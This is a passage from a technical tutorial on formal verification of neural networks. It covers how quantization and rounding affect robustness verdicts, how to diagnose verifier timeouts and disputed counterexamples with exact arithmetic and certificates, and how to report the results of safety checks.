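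### More bits don't always make a network safer

Giacobbe and colleagues show that a property that holds for a 6-bit network can fail for the 8-bit version, even though the 8-bit network is closer to the original. Rounding can produce the same effect in a single number. With ties rounded up, 5/16 (0.3125) becomes 1/2 when rounded to one binary digit after the point, 1/4 with two digits, and 3/8 with three. The property that the number exceeds 0.3 therefore holds with one digit, fails with two, and holds again with three.

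Robustness can behave in the same way. In one example, a network of seven neurons classifies the input 3/2 correctly with one, two or three digits after the point. If an attacker may change this input by at most 1, the network is robust with one or three digits. With two digits it is not, because it classifies 5/2 differently. At another input, only the two-digit version is robust. In this example, three digits give the same values as exact arithmetic, so verifying the real-number network would also give the wrong answer for the two-digit version.

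Giacobbe and colleagues found this on a trained network as well, an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons that they tested at precisions from 6 to 10 bits. Some results from Reluplex, a verifier for real-number networks, were false for the quantized versions, and such errors were more common with fewer bits. They arose because Reluplex analysed a different function, not because its arithmetic was faulty. Someone who plans to deploy several versions of a network therefore has to verify each one.

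### The cost of verifying every bit

In 2021 Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification can use operations on individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

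The proof starts from logical statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that makes this formula true". The right x₂ may depend on x₁, and with k "for every" variables there are 2ᵏ cases to cover. The proof puts the answers for all these cases into one neuron with 2ᵏ bits, and the specification checks the formula on every bit at once. The description of the network stays short because writing 2ᵏ takes only k + 1 binary digits. But with 30 such variables the neuron has more than a billion bits, while deployed networks use about 8 bits per neuron.

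At fixed precision, verification is only NP-complete, as it is for real-number networks. Alsmann and colleagues prove this both for linear-inequality specifications and for specifications that use individual bits. They attribute the PSPACE result to the richer specification language, whereas Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the networks. Neither explanation seems complete, since verification with bit-level specifications stays in NP when the precision is fixed. The PSPACE proof needs both the bitwise operations and the enormous neurons, so it does little to explain why verifiers struggle with ordinary 8-bit networks.

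A more practical reason is the shape of the functions. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, which suits linear programming, but a neuron quantized to 8 bits is a step function with up to 256 steps, which a straight line approximates poorly. Verifiers that model every bit have therefore relied mostly on SMT solvers, which are slow. The first such tool, by Giacobbe and colleagues, took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes to find an attack on the 890-neuron classifier.

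Henzinger and colleagues reduced this considerably. They tested a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 52,650 parameters, which is far smaller than the image networks in the verification competition. The table gives the percentage of instances each method solved with the same underlying solver.

| Largest change per pixel, in integer steps | Earlier method | Henzinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
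| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time on solved instances fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Most of the gain came from using interval bounds to find neurons that could never reach their lower or upper limit, which left the solver fewer cases to check. Without that step, the tool solved 88 instances instead of 318. Rounding error can't cause the remaining timeouts, because the solver and the network compute with the same integers. The number of cases is a more likely cause, because the success rate falls as the input set grows.

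Binarized networks are easier to handle exactly, though few people deploy them. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) builds the networks' counting rule into a logic solver, which also produces a proof that a separate program can check. The verdict applies to the network as it runs, with no allowance for rounding.

For networks with more bits, an approach similar to Murray's error bound takes less computation. It makes an allowance for how much the quantized network can differ from the original, and it has the same drawback as Murray's bound when the margin is smaller than that allowance. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) studies this kind of error using zonotopes, symmetric many-sided shapes that can enclose a set of values more tightly than a box.

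## How to find the cause of a failed check

Exact arithmetic makes it possible to identify some causes of failure by ruling out others. Suppose a check meets four conditions:

1. The verifier computes in integers or fractions and never rounds.
2. The running network computes the same function as the network the verifier analyses.
3. The verifier is deterministic and stops after a fixed number of steps, not a fixed number of seconds.
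4. Someone has proved the verifier's code correct, or a correct checker has accepted its certificates.

When all four conditions are met, the verifier cannot give a wrong verdict. If it gives no answer, the search had too many cases, the bounds rose too slowly or settled below zero, or the exact numbers took too much computation. But each condition is harder to meet than it looks, and meeting all four doesn't reveal which of these explanations is correct.

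### What the conditions leave open

Exact arithmetic can turn a rounding problem into a timeout, because the numbers can get longer with each layer. Suppose three layers each multiply a number x by 1 + 2⁻²⁰, and another part of the network multiplies x by 1 + 3·2⁻²⁰ + 3·2⁻⁴⁰. The exact difference between the two results is 2⁻⁶⁰x. A verifier that multiplies the weights together in double precision gets a difference of 0. An exact verifier keeps the difference, but it needs 61-bit numbers, and 20 more bits for each further layer.

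Solving equations can make the numbers far longer. The earlier estimate for 1,000 equations allowed for numbers of about 29,000 bits. Multiplying two of them by the method taught in school takes about 200,000 multiplications of 64-bit words. Faster methods exist, but they still take a lot of computation, and you can't tell from a timeout alone that long numbers caused it.

A step limit may count subproblems or machine operations. Long fractions use up a limit on machine operations, but they can't make a verifier reach a limit of 10,000 subproblems, although they may slow it down so much that someone stops it first. Recording both counts shows whether the verifier examined many subproblems or spent its time on a few.

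Time limits in seconds are harder to interpret, partly because they often depend on the total time available. Ladner and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds for the aircraft networks in the 2026 competition, which fits 186 instances into six hours. The original runs on those networks took anywhere from seconds to days.

A deterministic run is repeatable but may still be unusual. For instance, the solver SCIP solved one problem with only 2 of 100 random seeds. A deterministic verifier that always used one of the other 98 seeds would fail every time, making the problem look harder than it is.

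A network that computes entirely in integers can match the verified network bit for bit, but the verifier must also read the property correctly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original file format had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Suppose γ = 0 in the small network, so the margin is 0 everywhere. If the file defines a violation as μ(x) ≤ 0, the correct verdict is "violated", but a verifier whose parser reads ≤ as < will return "proved". Exact arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake, and neither would a certificate that starts from the parser's constraints. The 2026 version of the format has a formal grammar and shared parsers, which should make such errors rarer.

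Certificates are the more practical way to meet the fourth condition, but they only rule out wrong verdicts. If a bug makes the verifier split the same region repeatedly, the verifier produces no proof, so the checker has nothing to reject. Ruling out bugs as a cause of missing answers would require a proof about the verifier's own code.

Passing a set of tests is much weaker evidence. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) examined the top five entries in a contest for fast linear algebra on graphics processors. The programs compute a QR factorization, which writes a matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one. All five had passed every accuracy test in the contest. Each then failed between 3 and 357 of 1,050 test cases from the contest's own generator, with the same accuracy requirements. The contest's baseline,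 which calls NVIDIA's standard routine, passed them all. Four of the five programs contained special code for the kinds of matrices the generator produces.

Recording which part of a program produced each result can help locate a fault. One entry used its own fast methods on some matrices and a standard routine on others, and all three of its failures came from the fast methods. Verifiers can also use more than one method. For example, α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, so its log should show which component produced each verdict.

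Researchers can also prove parts of a verifier correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which checks the rules a verifier uses to carry bounds through each operation. For example, a rule that infers σ(z) ≤ u from z ≤ u is unsound, because σ(z) is 0 when u is negative. ProveSound represents all networks up to a certain size with a single symbolic network, then uses an SMT solver to search for cases where a rule gives an invalid bound. The size limits cover the number of neurons in the previous layer and the number of symbolic variables the rules use. A rule that passes is sound within those limits, but a programmer could still implement it incorrectly in separate code.

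Some verifiers simplify the network before analysing it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* points out that existing proof-producing tools don't support this step. It proposes two separate proofs, one that the property holds for the simplified network and one that the simplified network includes everything the original can do. If a checker rejects only the second proof, the place to look for the fault is the simplification step.

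### Why one verifier's timeout doesn't explain another's

Two verifiers, A and B, check the small network with γ = 2⁻³⁰ (about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and each is limited to 10,000 subproblems. A computes linear bounds in single precision and rounds them down. The x cancels, leaving γ + 1 − 1. Rounding γ + 1 down gives 1, so the bound is 0 on every part of the input set, and A never proves anything.

B uses interval arithmetic with exact fractions and examines the widest boxes first. Its bound on a box of width w is γ − w, so it needs boxes narrower than 2⁻³⁰. If it halves boxes, it has to examine more than four billion subproblems.

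Verifiers A and B both run out of steps on the same true property. A fails only because of rounding and would succeed immediately in double precision. Rounding plays no part in B's failure, so B's timeout is not evidence about why A fails, nor does it show that the instance itself is hard.

Exactness doesn't distinguish combinatorial difficulty from poor convergence either. B's queue of open subproblems keeps growing, as an exact verifier's would while working through the 2³⁰ cases that Relusplitter creates on a network with 30 inputs.

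### Tests that change one thing

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can run in either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but if a check fails in 32-bit and succeeds in 64-bit, that doesn't show that inaccurate bounds caused the failure. The change in precision can also change the search. Suppose the verifier scores two neurons to decide which to split, and the scores are 1 and 1 + 2⁻³⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic the scores are equal, so the verifier splits whichever neuron comes first in its list. In 64-bit it may choose the other one, which changes every later subproblem. The new search might finish sooner only because that split happened to work better.

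A better test keeps the search fixed. It saves the tree of splits from the original run, along with the slopes and multipliers used at each leaf, and recomputes only the bounds in higher precision. If the bound at an open leaf becomes positive, rounding error prevented the proof there. If the bound at a closed leaf becomes negative, the original proof of that leaf was invalid, although the property may still be true.

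The table lists this test and others that change or measure one thing at a time.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run with the same seed, threads and step limit | The verdict or number of subproblems changes | Nondeterminism in the verifier | A repeatable run can repeat an error or an unlucky choice |
| Replay the counterexample in fractions, using the stored weights | The margin is positive | A solver tolerance or a bug | The replay and the verifier may read the property differently |
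| Replay it in the deployed runtime | The margin's sign differs from the exact one | Rounding in the running network | The batch size, library or chip may differ from the deployed one |
| Recompute bounds on the saved tree in higher precision | A bound changes sign | Rounding in the verifier | Optimizing the slopes again also changes the bounds |
| Add iterations at one open subproblem | The bound rises above zero | Unfinished optimization | Other subproblems may fail for another reason |
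| Log the bounds and open subproblems | The bounds rise, but the queue keeps growing | Too many cases or slow refinement | A loose relaxation can produce the same log |
| Log the length of the numbers in an exact verifier | Longer numbers accompany slower subproblems | The cost of exact arithmetic | Later subproblems may also have more constraints |
| Enlarge the margin slightly | The verifier finds a proof | Bounds that were slightly too low | Rounding and loose relaxations both respond to this |

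For a counterexample, the two replays are a good place to start because each takes only one run of the network. For a timeout, the log usually helps in choosing what to try next. The Difficulty Profile of Troxell and colleagues can also help, but it doesn't measure rounding.

### Diagnosing a timeout

Suppose someone knows only that verifier A ran out of steps on the small network with γ = 2⁻³⁰. Repeating the run gives the same result after the same 10,000 subproblems, so there is no sign of nondeterminism. The log contains a bound of 0 at every subproblem. Splitting would normally raise the bound even if refinement were slow, so A's relaxation may be too loose, or rounding may be hiding a small positive bound.

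Recomputing the bound in double precision distinguishes these explanations. The bound for the whole input set is then 2⁻³⁰ instead of 0, which proves the property. The relaxation and the splits did not change, so rounding must have caused the failure.

In verifier B's log, the lowest bound starts near −1 and has risen to about −0.00024 when the limit stops the run. Higher precision can't help, because B already computes exactly. Extrapolating from two box widths, with the formula from the section on convergence, gives a limit of exactly γ for the bound, so the bounds will eventually become positive and the problem is slow refinement. Replacing B's interval arithmetic with linear bounds, still in fractions, proves the property in one step.

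Enlarging the margin can also help tell the causes apart, especially if one repeats the test with a larger step limit. The table gives the approximate smallest increase in γ that lets a verifier finish. The last row is for an exact verifier with linear bounds, run on the 30-input network after Relusplitter has modified it.

| Verifier and network | Increase needed with 10,000 subproblems | Increase needed with 20,000 |
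|---|---|---|
| A, small network, γ = 2⁻³⁰ | 0.00000012 | 0.00000012 |
| B, small network, γ = 2⁻³⁰ | 0.00024 | 0.00012 |
| Exact linear bounds, 30 inputs, γ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.15 |

More subproblems don't help A, because its error is the same everywhere. For B, doubling the limit allows one more round of halving, which halves the loss in each box and so halves the increase needed. On the 30-input network, doubling the limit lets the verifier split on one more input, which reduces the increase needed by only 0.25.

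A relaxation that is too loose can also make the required increase constant. A verifier that uses linear bounds on the modified small network with γ = 0.1 and never splits needs an increase of 0.15 however long it runs. That is more than a million times A's shortfall and far too large to come from rounding in a network this small.

Real searches are less regular than these, and several causes may act at once. The required increase in the margin might stay constant and then drop suddenly when the verifier makes a useful split. Enlarging the margin also changes the instance, so a proof obtained this way gives evidence about the verifier but doesn't establish the original property.

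### Diagnosing a disputed counterexample

Now suppose one verifier reports "proved" and another reports "violated" with a counterexample. The deployed program computes the small network's margin in single precision as

((σ(x + 1) − σ(x)) − 1) + γ.

The table gives the results of replaying three such counterexamples in fractions and in the deployed program.

| γ | Reported x | Exact margin | Program's margin | Conclusion |
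|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1/4 | 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻⁷ | The counterexample is false |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻³⁰ | −63 · 2⁻³⁰ | The real-number network satisfies the property, but the running one doesn't |
| −10⁻⁷ | 1/4 | −10⁻⁷ | About −10⁻⁷ | "Proved" is false |

For γ = 10⁻⁷, either a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶ or a bug could explain the false counterexample. Checking the same input again with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ should help show which. If the solver now rejects the input, the tolerance was the cause. If it still accepts the input, the constraints it received probably don't match the network.

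With γ = 2⁻³⁰, both verifiers may be correct, because one may have analysed the real-number network and the other the program. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the program should treat the property as violated, because the program returns a negative margin on an input it could receive. Moving to double precision removes this counterexample, but proving the property for the new program would still require an error bound or an analysis of its code.

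A violation can also disappear when the network runs. With γ = −10⁻⁸, a program that subtracts 1 before σ(x) returns a positive margin at x = 3 · 2⁻²⁵, as in the earlier example of a rounded bound. Someone who replayed only that input would wrongly dismiss the counterexample. The same program returns −10⁻⁸ at x = 0, so it's worth trying other inputs before concluding the program is safe.

The exact replay has to use the weights as the file stores them. Single precision can't represent 10⁻⁷ exactly, for example, so the stored value is slightly different. The difference is harmless here but could reverse the sign of a smaller margin. If the deployed program is nondeterministic, one successful replay is not enough, since another run might add the numbers in a different order.

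### Comparing computed bounds with sampled runs

When a verifier wrongly reports a property as proved, there is no counterexample to replay. The verifier ACT therefore has a built-in check for bad bounds. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares each neuron's value with the bounds it has computed. If a value falls outside its bounds, either the value or the bounds must be wrong. The check works without knowing in advance whether the property is true.

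Ladner and colleagues attribute the method to a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui. Their summary of ACT doesn't report any errors that the check has found.

The artificial bugs in *SoundnessBench* give some idea of what such a check could catch. *SoundnessBench* tests its problems by introducing bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrinks the input set from ε to (1 − α)·ε and pulls the bounds on internal neurons toward the neurons' values at the central image. The other randomly drops some of the subproblems created by each split.

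On the small network, the central input is 1/2, where σ(x + 1) is 1.5. With α = 0.1, the bug narrows this neuron's bounds from [1, 2] to [1.05, 1.95]. One in ten random inputs gives a value outside the narrowed bounds, so 50 samples would miss the bug only about 0.5% of the time. The samples must come from the original input set, because samples from the verifier's own shrunken set would not reveal the missing inputs.

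Random sampling works much less well with many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. The sum can reach 784, but its standard deviation over uniform random inputs is only about 16. If a bug halved the upper bound to 392, random samples would almost certainly never expose it, but setting every input to 1 would. For a neuron in the first layer, choosing each input according to the sign of its weight always gives the largest value. Deeper neurons would need a proper search.

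Dropping subproblems is a different kind of error, because the bounds on the remaining ones can all be correct. If a verifier splits the small network's input range at 1/2 and drops the upper half, comparing values with bounds in the lower half won't reveal the error. The check would also have to confirm that every sampled input, such as x = 0.7, belongs to some subproblem. A certificate checker detects the error without sampling, since it has to confirm that the leaves cover the whole input set.

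ACT received ten penalties in the 2026 competition, including three on the aircraft networks. Three other tools settled all 186 of those instances and found 47 violations. ACT received credit for 46 of these, so at least two of its three penalties must be for reporting violations of properties that the other tools proved. Replaying the reported input would probably catch such a mistake, but comparing samples with bounds might not.

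### Reporting the result of a safety check

A safety check has not passed if the verifier gives no answer. The competition counts a property as true if no tool finds a valid counterexample. That may be reasonable for scoring, but using the same rule to decide whether to deploy a network could be dangerous.

In the 2026 results, for example, one set of 62 instances concerns networks that predict how much longer a piece of aircraft equipment will last. The tool CORA proved 45 of the properties and gave no creditable answer on the other 17. Seven other tools settled the whole set and found that all 17 were violated. Anyone who used only CORA and counted a missing answer as a pass would have approved 17 instances with known counterexamples.

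On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the tool n2v left 68 instances unsettled. The property was violated in nine of them, so most of the unsettled properties were true. The share of violated properties varies too much between tools and problem sets for a missing answer to be reliable evidence about the network.

Counting a missing answer as a violation would also be wrong, because it would treat a limit of the verifier as a fault in the network. A report should give separate counts for "proved", "violated" and "no answer". If the verifier has certified part of the input set, the report can state which part, and the operator may be able to restrict the network to those inputs.

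To let someone else diagnose a failure later, the record of a check should contain:

- the exact network and property files, with a hash of each;
- the verifier's version, settings, number format, tolerances and random seed;
- the step and time limits, and how much of each the run used;
- the function the verdict applies to, whether the real-number network or the program on a named runtime and chip;
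- the certificate or counterexample, and the results of checking it;
- for a missing answer, the error message, the lowest open bound, the number of open subproblems and, in an exact verifier, the length of the longest numbers.

Most of this is easy to save during a run and may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. The competition already records part of it. Ladner and colleagues list the exact version of the submitted code for most teams, and the versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python used to replay counterexamples. They also say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs for their "proved" verdicts.

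Aviation guidance for conventional software already calls for some of the same evidence. DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C, says developers should justify that each analysis method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. They should also describe and justify their assumptions, including those about the target computer. By that standard, a proof about a real-number network is incomplete until someone accounts for rounding on the chip. In 2023, the European aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a report on formal methods for machine learning.

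The strongest kinds of evidence are available only for small networks. The table gives the largest network that researchers tried for each of several kinds of check in the experiments described so far. These sizes are not fixed limits.

| Kind of check | Largest network tried |
|---|---|
| Certificates, with a checker mostly proved correct | 137 ReLUs |
| Certificates, with an exact but unproved checker | 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters |
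| Certificates, with a checker that rounds | 1,750 ReLUs, about 575,000 parameters |
| Exact analysis of a quantized image classifier | 52,650 parameters |
| Analysis of floating-point C code | About 170,000 parameters |

The last figure is the size of the largest network in Manino and colleagues' problem set. The tools did not settle most of the problems in that set. By comparison, the largest network in the 2026 competition, which doesn't require certificates for proofs, has 138 million parameters.
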